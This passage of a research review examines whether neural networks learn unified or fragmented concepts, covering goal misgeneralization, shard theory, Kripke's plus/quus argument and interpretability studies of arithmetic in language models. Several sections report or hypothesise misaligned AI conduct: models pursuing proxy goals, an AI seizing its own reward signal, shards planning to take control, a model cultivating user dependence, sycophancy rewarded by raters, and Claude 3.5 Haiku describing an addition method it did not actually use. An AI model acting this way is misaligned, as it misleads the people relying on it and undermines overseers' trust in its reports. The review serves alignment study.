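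A model's answers alone cannot show whether it uses a unified concept or fragmented procedures. Anyone can describe a set of procedures, including the step that chooses among them, as a single function, or split a single function into cases that all follow the same rule. The difference therefore has to lie in how the model arrives at its answers. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024), a philosophical paper on neural networks, similarly argues that finding a rule that matches a system's behaviour does not establish that the rule structures that behaviour. It adds that philosophers still have no objective way to determine whether it does.

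Most real networks probably fall between fragmented procedures and a unified concept. A model might use separate rules for short and long sums but read the digits with the same components in both. So it makes more sense to ask how much processing two kinds of case share than to ask whether the model is fragmented or unified.

### Three tests

Suppose researchers ablate the components that a model relies on for two-digit sums, and its accuracy on those sums falls from 100% to 30%. If its accuracy on three-digit sums falls to 35%, the two kinds of sum probably share a mechanism, but if it stays at 98%, they probably don't. Ablating the components used for one kind of case should harm every kind in a unified learner, but mostly that one kind in a fragmented learner.

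This test can mistake a fragmented learner for a unified one, or the reverse. A fragmented learner needs c(x) to sort its inputs, so ablating the part that computes c(x) would make it fail on every kind of case and look unified. Ablating a part that reads text would have the same effect, though researchers can partly guard against this by checking that the model can still do unrelated tasks. Redundancy can make a unified learner look fragmented, because a backup route can hide the fact that two kinds of case share a mechanism.

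Another test is to correct the model in one kind of case and see whether the correction spreads. Suppose a model rounds halves up, so that 2.5 becomes 3, and researchers retrain it, using only prices, to round halves to the nearest even number, so that 2.5 becomes 2. If one mechanism does all the rounding, the model should now round weights and distances the new way too. But retraining can also add an exception for prices and leave the old mechanism alone, in which case the test creates the fragmentation it was meant to detect. Light retraining makes this less likely. The test also requires that the correction work on the cases used in retraining. After corrective training, some of the option-A models kept choosing A in other subjects, but this would be a failure to spread only if they had stopped choosing A on the questions used to correct them.

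The last test changes surface features, such as names and settings, but keeps the structure of the problem. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, used 214 pairs of word problems suited to this test. In one pair, the first problem is about a woman who collects eggs, eats some, bakes with others and sells the rest, and the second is about a laboratory that does much the same with ceramic blanks. The expression (a − b − c) × d solves both. A model with a unified concept should handle both problems the same way, apart from arithmetic errors.

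What counts as a surface feature depends on the concept a researcher has in mind. For a model that always chooses option A, the mathematics in a question is a surface feature, and only the position of the options matters. If researchers only changed surface features and checked that the behaviour stayed the same, a model that gives the same answer to everything would pass. They therefore also need to change a feature that should matter and check that the behaviour changes with it.

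These three tests could easily give conflicting results, as the eight tests of decimal knowledge did in children, and a result would be more convincing if all three matched. But even a perfect match would show only that a model is unified.

### Four kinds of learner

Because the tests are silent about what the trainers wanted, a model's knowledge needs two labels.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
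| **Unified** | One concept, which matches the trainers' goal. The model should pursue that goal in new cases. | One concept, which matched the goal only in training. The model should pursue the same wrong goal across new cases. |
| **Fragmented** | Separate rules, each right for its own kind of case. Results in new cases should be patchy. | Separate rules, each with its own proxy. Results should be patchy, with a wrong goal where a new case triggers the wrong rule. |

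An invented example shows how the four come apart. A shop trains models to decide refund requests, and it wants them to approve a request exactly when the item arrived faulty. The training requests concern clothes, books, toys and food. In all four settings, customers with a faulty item happened to attach a photo and other customers did not. Four models each get 100% in every setting, by different means:

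- The unified, intended model works out whether the item was faulty.
- The unified, unintended model approves any request with a photo.
- The fragmented, intended model looks for tears in clothes, missing pages in books, broken parts in toys and spoilage in food.
- The fragmented, unintended model goes by photos for toys, long messages for clothes, angry wording for books and quick complaints for food, each of which matched the faults in its own setting.

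The shop then starts selling electronics and receives 100 requests, 50 of them for faulty items. Only 10 of those 50 customers attach a photo, since a dead battery doesn't show in one. Forty of the other 50 customers attach a photo, because the website now asks for one of any unwanted item.

Both fragmented models have to treat electronics as a familiar type of product. Suppose each sorts 40 of the requests as toys and 60 as other goods, with the same mix of faults and photos in each group. The fragmented, intended model checks the 40 for broken parts and gets them all right. It finds no tears, missing pages or spoilage in the other 60, so it refuses them all and gets 30 right. The fragmented, unintended model uses the photo rule on the 40 and gets 8 right. Its other proxies are unrelated to faults in electronics, so it gets about half of the 60 right by chance.

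| Model | Each of the four training settings | Electronics: right decisions | Electronics: decisions that fit "approve if there is a photo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified, intended | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Unified, unintended | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Fragmented, intended | 100% | 70% | 38% |
| Fragmented, unintended | 100% | 38% | 70% |

The unified, unintended model does far worse than chance, but one simple goal explains all its behavior. This is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense if the model could also judge faults after a little tuning, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. Neither goal fully explains what the fragmented models do, and their results look more like a capability failure with good performance in some areas.

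Fragmentation can still produce a wrong goal if the new case triggers the wrong rule. If the fragmented, unintended model had sorted all 100 requests as toys, it would have approved every request with a photo and no others, like the unified, unintended model. The fragmented, intended model would have scored 100% with the same sorting. Testing in one new setting therefore isn't enough to tell a fragmented model from a unified one. Across several settings, the unified, unintended model should keep following photos, while the fragmented one should change its behaviour depending on which rule each setting triggers.

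### Goals that depend on the context

At least one real network seems to have a goal that changes with its surroundings. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) then tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and the path forked between the cheese and the corner. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes its behavior well.

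A simple statistical model used three distances to predict which way the agent would go. It was right 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Straight-line distance helps little in planning a route through walls, and Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. In the notation above, c(x) depends partly on how close the cheese looks, though the statistical model still mispredicted more than a sixth of the choices.

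They also found part of the mechanism that draws the network to the cheese. One layer of the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the maze, and 11 of them tracked the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often drew the network towards the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the network more effectively, so the network must have other cheese-seeking parts that nobody has found.

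Alex Turner, one of the maze researchers, had already proposed a similar general theory with Quintin Pope in 2022. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences *shards*, and rewarding experiences create them. For example, when a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds, and whatever thoughts led to the smile become more likely in similar situations. *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells their example of a baby who enjoys juice and gradually learns to grab the pouch, move around to find it, and picture where it might be. AI systems might form values in the same way, because developers often train them with rewards too.

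Shard theory describes an agent that resembles the fragmented learner, with two differences. First, several shards can be active at once and influence the same plan, so the process is more like a weighted vote than a switch between procedures. Second, shards usually concern things in the agent's picture of the world, such as juice, so an agent could have a unified concept of juice and still want it only in certain contexts. Finding unified knowledge in a model therefore does not show whether its goals are unified.

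The theory's supporters are fairly hopeful that if developers understood how rewards produce shards, they might be able to give a model good values without writing down a perfect goal. But nobody has yet defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network. *What should we think about shard theory* asks whether the theory is only meant to cover an intermediate stage, since it also predicts that shards will eventually plan strategically to take control.

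*Value systematization* describes one way an agent could leave that stage, by coming to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The essay presents this as the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals. Suppose the fragmented refund model came to treat all its checks as ways of stopping customers from complaining. That goal would account for most of its old decisions, but the model would also refund anyone who complained loudly enough. In the two-by-two table, it would have moved up a row and into the wrong column. The essay's claim is a conjecture about systems far more capable than a maze solver, and the maze results can't confirm it or rule it out.

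### Plus and quus

Could trainers at least count on a unified model to learn the right concept if they gave it enough examples? An argument that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein and published in 1982 suggests that they couldn't. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" this person always meant *quus*:

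x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quus. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 in ordinary arithmetic, but asks which fact about the person made "plus" stand for addition rather than quus. Kripke concludes that no such fact exists.

Barman and colleagues apply this to language models by treating the training data as the person's past sums. Out-of-distribution tests don't solve the problem, because passing one only adds more sums to a finite list. A model that adds 40-digit numbers perfectly might still follow a rule that differs from addition at 41 digits.

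A preference for unified rules would exclude only some of the wrong rules a model might learn. It would favor plus over quus, because the definition of quus has two cases, and an ablation study of a model that had learned quus might even find the component that checks for 57. But many rival rules are no more fragmented than the intended one. For example, "approve if there is a photo" has as many cases as "approve if the item is faulty". Whether a rule looks unified also depends on which concepts one starts with. Someone brought up on quus would have to define addition by cases, as quus when both numbers are below 57 and as something else otherwise.

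A more practical reply is that, because of its inductive bias, a given design may hardly ever learn most quus-like rules. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports a quus-like rule that arose in training. Machines that had learned binary addition from inputs of up to ten symbols agreed with addition on the sums they had seen but departed from it on longer ones. Training on inputs of up to twenty symbols nearly removed the problem, and those machines correctly added at least 99.2% of pairs of 100-bit numbers. Infinitely many wrong rules still fitted the twenty-symbol examples, so the design must have favored addition over those rules.

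Some researchers have tried to define mathematically what makes a function rule-like. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) proposes a symmetry for functions on lists, in which deleting certain items before applying the function gives the same result as deleting them afterwards. Reversing a list has this property. The behaviour of such a function on short lists limits what it can do on long ones, which rules out many quus-like functions that follow a rule on short lists but depart from it on long ones.

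Barman and colleagues agree that biases help. In one of their experiments, an aid that lined up the digits of two numbers let a small model add longer numbers than it could before, and they attribute most of the improvement to the added bias. They take this as support for their view, because the examples alone did not determine the rule. That seems right, but it leaves trainers with an easier problem than Kripke's, because they only have to exclude the rules their model is likely to learn, rather than every conceivable rule.

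Inductive bias may not favour the *intended* rule. A preference for simple rules helps with addition, which is simpler than quus, but could do harm with the refund requests, since a photo is much easier to detect than a fault. After another of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues concluded that trainers may need more varied environments or a different inductive bias.

Kripke answered the paradox by appealing to shared practice. An answer of 125 is correct because other people who add would not correct it, and no fact inside one person's head has to guarantee it. Barman and colleagues point out that this helps speakers more than models. Other people correct a speaker throughout life, while a benchmark only records past judgements about fixed cases. This contrast is slightly overstated for models in use, since developers keep correcting them, though only for mistakes that somebody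 notices. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also answers the paradox by appealing to norms, but holds that the norms rest on meaning rather than meaning on the norms.

For refund requests, shared practice would settle what the shop and its customers count as a faulty item, but not what a particular model had learned, because, as Barman and colleagues note, practice does not show which capacity produces the right answers. Trainers can learn from practice which column of the table they want, but they still have to find out which cell the model is in.

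### Armstrong's case for value generalization

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) that most alignment failures are failures to generalize values.

Armstrong starts from the fact that people state their goals in terms of features of the world as they picture it, such as money, health or suffering. When new options or new kinds of being change that picture, the old terms may no longer determine what to do. A capable AI will tend to seek out such situations, because a formal goal is often easiest to satisfy where doing so no longer serves its purpose. An AI that exploits a proxy has extended it beyond the range where it worked, and one that seizes control of its own reward signal has mistaken a report of success for success. Armstrong concludes that alignment needs an ability to extend values sensibly, and that this ability has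 to be built into the AI's goals, because an AI could know what people would want and still not act on it.

He also thinks values are harder to generalize than facts. Scientists could drop vitalism, the idea of a special life force, once it stopped being useful. An AI whose goal is to avoid human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering when its picture of the world changes. It has to work out what suffering now means, and it can't check its answer by experiment.

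According to Armstrong, an agent in a new situation has to notice that the situation is new, pick out the features that matter, and only then decide. He thinks current language models are good at deciding but weak at the first two steps. In *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, he retells the story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped. Armstrong described the chicken to the model Claude Fable 5 as a small, pale, stupid fellow, and the model took it for a human. A reader replied that Diogenes' audience could see the bird, whereas the model had only a few misleading words. This is a good objection, and a single trial would not prove much anyway.

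The larger claim is hard to test because it is so broad. If any bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation counts as a failure to generalize values, most alignment failures count almost by definition. Armstrong admits that his case rests on a judgement call that these problems belong together. The refund models give some reason to doubt that they do. The fragmented, intended model fails on electronics because its rules don't cover them, while the unified, unintended model easily extends the wrong rule. A method that helped models extend what they had learned might fix the first model and do nothing for the second, unless it also changed what the second was extending.

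*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, places the problem earlier, in training itself, before the model encounters anything new. Training rewards whatever scores best, which might not be an AI that shares its trainers' values. For example, human raters may reward agreeableness over sincerity. In that case, the model has no good values to extend.

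There may also be no single concept of good conduct to learn. *Complexity of value* sets out the thesis that good conduct has no simple core, so an AI trained to behave well on problems A, B and C may behave badly on a very different problem D. Human values may have no equivalent of the short definition of addition, which covers every pair of numbers. If so, a model that had reduced good conduct to one simple idea would probably have the wrong idea, and a model with many separate rules, each sound in its own area, might be safer. The thesis is controversial, and values are at least connected by reasons. For example, someone who exercises only for their health will stop if exercise starts to harm it.

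### Where the comparison with students breaks down

A mathematics teacher knows the right concept, and textbooks state it. A pupil who learns what the equals sign means has learned a concept that is both unified and intended. Some children learn a wrong general principle, like those who thought that order makes no difference in subtraction, but any competent teacher can show them a counterexample. AI trainers often lack a complete statement of the goal they want a model to learn, so they may not recognize a counterexample when they see one.

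Mistakes in mathematics also tend to get noticed. The Goodfire essay imagines a model that has picked up a false belief that logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. Eventually a calculation that depends on a logarithm goes wrong, and a capable model can trace the error and fix it. But a model that has picked up a wish to make people depend on it may find that its plans work well. If it examines the wish, it will judge it by the values it already has. The essay argues that flawed skills therefore tend to correct themselves and flawed values do not. If that is right, research on how pupils overcome misconceptions will make wrong goals look easier to repair than they are.

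A pupil who writes 12 in the blank is usually trying to get the sum right, so a better grasp of the equals sign helps. But some of the option-A models had already computed the correct answer when they chose another one, so more mathematical understanding would not have changed their choice.

Finally, a test of understanding has to use unfamiliar problems, which are harder to find for a language model than for a child. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali could be fairly sure that ten-year-olds had seen few equations with the blank in an unusual place. A language model's training data may include nearly everything its testers have read, and Barman and colleagues warn that it may have included the original versions of their word problems for the models they tested.

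## How language models do arithmetic

Addition is a good place to look for fragmented procedures because nobody disputes the right answer and schools teach a short, general method for finding it. Researchers who look inside language models that add correctly have generally found something messier than that method. Some describe a large collection of partial rules, while others describe a single method based on angles, even though they studied some of the same models.

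Most of these studies cover small models, or answers given in a single pass without written working. Current systems write out their steps or use tools, and they solve research problems in mathematics. The findings are therefore evidence about how models compute, but they do not show the limits of what AI can now do.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models add by a general algorithm or by memorizing sums. They studied four models with between 6 and 70 billion weights, using bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Models split text into pieces called tokens, and every number in these problems was small enough to be one token. So a model had to produce the answer, 158, all at once rather than digit by digit.

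To find the components involved in arithmetic, the researchers used *activation patching*, the form of ablation that replaces a component's output with its output on another input. If substituting a component's output from "21 + 17 =" makes the model less likely to answer "226 − 68 =" with 158, that component helps produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads move the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers compute the answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all other components with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance.

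In the later layers, about 200 *neurons* per layer (1.5% of them) did most of the arithmetic. A neuron is a single unit that becomes active on some inputs and then makes certain outputs more likely. One neuron became active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely. Others became active when the first number was even, when the result left a particular remainder when divided by some number, or when the two numbers were equal. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules *heuristics*, and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one.

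No single heuristic can work out 226 − 68, but several together can. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours answers from 140 to 165, and a third favours answers ending in 8. The only answer all three favour is 158.

Ablation experiments supported this explanation. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it covered fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other sums fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots of the model from its training, removing 25 neurons per layer chosen to match a particular sum brought accuracy close to zero. This happened from the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

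Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed sums had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The model's errors therefore do not appear to come from a shortage of relevant heuristics, unlike those of children with subtraction bugs, who fail where they lack a step.

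The researchers chose the heuristic types themselves after looking at what neurons responded to, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. They also warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

### Two routes to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the model and looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that tend to have a recognizable meaning. They mapped which features influenced which others, and tested such maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

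The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel pathways. One approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes only the last digit, but exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

The last-digit pathway works like a memorized addition table, which many people also use. A pupil would write down the 5 from 6 + 9 = 15 and carry the 1, but neither pathway carries. The carry is unnecessary because the approximate total already puts the answer in the nineties.

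When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found that it had used the same two pathways as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to do sums by a separate process, so its explanations need not match its method. Erlwanger could discover Benny's strange rules for decimals by interviewing him, but an interviewer who trusted Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer would have been wrong about how it added.

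The model also reuses its partial rules widely. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active on a table of astronomical observations, in which a measurement began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, so it should end at minute 45. The feature was also active on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Unlike the children's rule about crossing out a repeated number, this rule is narrow in content but applies far beyond written sums.

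These results are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Numbers on a helix

Two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues examined, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, also appear in a study that reaches a different verdict. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that these models and Llama3.1-8B do use an algorithm. The models represent a number n roughly as a combination of these quantities:

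n, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows with n. Each cosine and sine pair places n on a circle, which n goes around once every T steps. On the circle with T = 10, for example, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the representation a generalized helix.

A model can add two numbers on a circle by adding their angles, a method known as the *Clock* algorithm. For 36 + 59, the calculation on two of the circles would be:

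| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 |

The larger circle would be enough for any sum below 100 if the model could read it with perfect precision. But one step on it is only 3.6°, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. A step on the smaller circle is 36°, so the same noise is less likely to change the last digit. A model that combined the two circles would have an approximate total and an exact last digit, much like the two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

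In GPT-J, attention heads carry the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 mostly build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of the important neurons with formulas based on the helices, which kept roughly 75% of the performance the real activity gave.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not identify the step that combines the two helices. It suggests that the model uses an identity such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not isolate the calculation. It also notes that the Clock may be only one of several methods in the same model. The helix for the sum mattered least in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition, which got 98% of sums right.

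The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons in different words. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 as implementing a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading off one point on the circle with T = 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features like these, but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

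### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers first found the Clock algorithm in much smaller networks trained on *modular addition*, which wraps round after a fixed number n, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer solved it by placing numbers on circles and adding their angles. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, explains that the network first memorized its training examples, then learned the general method, and finally lost the memorized answers. This is one of the clearest cases of a single mechanism replacing separate memorized answers.

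The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a rival method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Instead of adding angles, a *Pizza* network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. If the angles of the two numbers are α and β, the average is

½(cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) = cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The last bracket depends only on the sum of the angles, so the averages of all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the pairs 9 and 5, 12 and 2, and 8 and 6 all add up to 2, and their averages all fall on the line from 1 to 7. The method cannot determine the answer when two numbers lie opposite each other, like 10 and 4, because their average is the centre, which is on every line. A network can get round this by also using circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

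The Clock has to multiply its inputs together, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which a standard network layer computes easily. Zhong and colleagues found that training settings could determine which method a network learned, and that some networks contained both. Training therefore did not seem to produce the same algorithm every time, even for a task this simple.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers in that range meet each condition, but only 10 meets both.

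The networks do something similar but less exact. Each neuron in the first layer responds when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers, which lie close together on one of the network's circles. No neuron identifies the answer alone. In the researchers' idealized model, each candidate answer k receives a total score

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n), summed over the frequencies f that the network has learned

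where each frequency corresponds to one circle. If k is the right answer, every term equals 1. For a wrong k, some terms are smaller, and a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and this matched what they found in trained networks over a wide range of n. They also replaced neurons with simple waves of the predicted form, in networks with one to four layers, and in a large share of the training settings accuracy did not fall.

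On this view, the Clock and the Pizza share an abstract algorithm but carry it out differently, much as two programs might run the same search but store their lists differently. The successful prediction about the number of circles is a good reason to take the idea seriously. But an earlier proposal for an algorithm common to modular addition and the reordering of lists failed when other researchers examined networks trained on reordering. McCracken and colleagues' account fits both tasks, though they have not tested it on the many related tasks in between.

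### The trouble with carrying

Modular addition of whole numbers involves no carrying. In ordinary addition of longer numbers, carrying lets a digit at the far right change one at the far left, and the evidence that models use a single algorithm for this is weaker.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on addition dealt with each digit in a separate stream and used different algorithms for different positions. It did badly on one rare type of sum. (Parts of a later addition model also proved reusable for subtraction, as Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) showed in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*.)

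Language models usually write an answer from left to right, so they have to anticipate a carry before they reach the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that they look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and the 1 carried from the ones column makes 10, so a 1 is carried to the hundreds and the answer is 402. A model that looked only one digit ahead would miss the carry from the ones column and start its answer with 3. It would still get most exercises right, like the child who can borrow except from a zero.

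Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that a few attention heads control carrying, each handling carries of a different length. This arrangement nearly fits the definition of a fragmented learner, and they link it to models' difficulty with long numbers.

In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), Yao Yan found a more orderly sequence in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a value from a model's internal activity. From earlier to later layers, Yan could first read the layout of the sum, then the digit sums and carries, then the result as a whole, and finally the next piece of the answer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

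In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) used probes to read carries from the internal activity of a model, Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then swapped the relevant activity between pairs of sums that differed in one carry. If the model used the carry that the probes had found, exactly one digit of its answer should have changed. One swapping method produced the predicted answer in at most 12.5% of 64 cases, and another never did. The result shows that probes alone are not enough to establish that a model has a carrying mechanism. It does not rule one out, because the model may spread its carries over many components, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

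### Swapped numbers and invented digits

Other researchers test whether a model behaves as though it had a rule, without examining its internals. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested 12 models on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They reasoned that a model that really grasps addition should get B + A right whenever it gets A + B right, should still add correctly when unfamiliar symbols replace the digits, and should not become more accurate as the numbers get longer.

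The symbols caused the most dramatic failures:

| Model | Correct with ordinary digits | Correct with invented symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |

Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule seems too strong. Someone who understood addition perfectly would also struggle to add two 15-digit numbers in an unfamiliar alphabet without pen and paper. The test combines addition with translation, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored under 1% on mapping the symbols, so it may have failed before it started adding.

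Training on written reasoning narrowed the gap between digits and symbols in some models. Yan and colleagues also scored how well models added the digits in each position. Llama3.1-8B scored 20% with ordinary digits and 0.1% with symbols, while a version of it trained on another model's reasoning scored 46% and 40%. This improvement suggests that the original model's failure with symbols was not due to a fixed inability to represent the rule. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, fell from 89% with digits to 20% with symbols.

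The swapped sums are weaker evidence than they look. With random sampling switched off, Qwen2.5-7B got a sum right in one order and wrong in the other in about 15% of 50,000 pairs. Its overall accuracy was 83%, so if its mistakes had been independent, 28% of pairs (2 × 0.83 × 0.17) would have been right in only one order. A model that makes many mistakes will often get only one order right, whether or not it has a rule for addition. Stronger evidence comes from pairs that a model consistently got right in one order and wrong in the other over ten attempts with random sampling switched on. These made up about 0.1% of pairs on average for three small models, but 3.5% for Llama3.3-70B.

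It is unclear whether models do better on longer numbers. Yan and colleagues report that accuracy often falls at four to six digits and recovers at eight to ten. But their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B show a fairly steady fall from 99% on one-digit numbers to 58% on twenty-digit ones, with a flat stretch in the middle.

Other work suggests that models can learn that the order of terms makes no difference. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), models learned this from a limited sample of six-term expressions and applied it to new ones with over 99% accuracy. They also did so with an invented operator, for which they could not have relied on what they already knew about "+".

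The fine-tuning results are stronger evidence of separate procedures. After Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sums in ordinary digits, its accuracy on them rose from 83% to 97%, but its accuracy with symbols was zero. When they fine-tuned it on symbols instead, it reached 31% with symbols and fell to zero with ordinary digits. If the model used one mechanism to add in both notations, training it in one should have improved its accuracy in the other. But heavy fine-tuning can also teach a model to write only in the notation it was just trained on, which would hide any shared skill.

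Changing the format of a calculation while keeping its digits gives almost the opposite result. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) followed up the work on heuristics by testing three Llama models on the same calculations written as equations, Python code and word problems. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. Removing these neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Llama-3-8B sometimes solved a calculation in another format but failed when it was written as a plain equation. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one fixed over 97% of these failures for addition and subtraction.

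Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state. They have shown this only for the last stage of the calculation. Some of the neurons they copied respond to the result itself, so the copying may have partly transferred a finished answer. They did not intervene on the earlier layers or the attention heads, so a model could still have separate ways of extracting the numbers from an equation and from a story.

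### Many rules or one method

Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with an algorithm, but enough heuristics working together may be an algorithm. Even the addition method taught in school depends on memorized facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15. In the modular-addition networks, each neuron responds to a loose group of numbers and looks like one more heuristic, yet together the neurons give the right answer to every sum, for reasons that McCracken and colleagues can state as a theorem. Whether a researcher would call such a network fragmented or unified depends on whether they examine its neurons one by one or their combined effect.

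This objection is right about the small networks. It is less convincing for large language models, because any set of procedures can be redescribed as a single function. A higher-level description is justified only if it predicts something, as the shared template predicted how many circles a network would need. Nobody has found a description of the heuristics in Llama3-8B that makes such predictions, or shown why the heuristics should cover every sum. They don't, since the model still makes mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark come closest to a general account of how such models add, but it leaves out the step that combines the two numbers.

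Still, a bag of heuristics is less fragmented than the fragmented learner defined earlier, which applies only one rule to each problem. In Llama3-8B, many heuristics act on the same sum and their effects add up, so when one was removed, the model lost only part of its accuracy on the sums that heuristic covered.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask which cases share a mechanism. Llama-3-8B uses largely the same late stages of addition for equations, code and stories. Different operations share less, since Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations were unique to that operation. Carries of different lengths seem to rely on different attention heads. Because trainers want the right sum, even a badly fragmented adder mostly has the intended goal, and when it fails, it gives wrong answers rather than skillfully pursuing a different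 goal.

A model may also have several complete methods and choose among them inconsistently. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that when Gemini Pro added numbers in its own way, its errors varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made it list the digits and follow one fixed procedure, its errors fell on the same smooth curve as those of two other models. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro may have been choosing different algorithms for different lengths.

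Writing out the steps may therefore give a model a more uniform method than it uses in a single pass. Dalton compared three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training, the last of which was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Only the last version became significantly more accurate when it showed its working, by about 6 percentage points. The two earlier versions also became more accurate when Dalton gave them the last version's working, so they could follow a good procedure that they did not reliably write themselves.

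## Why some models handle longer inputs than they were trained on

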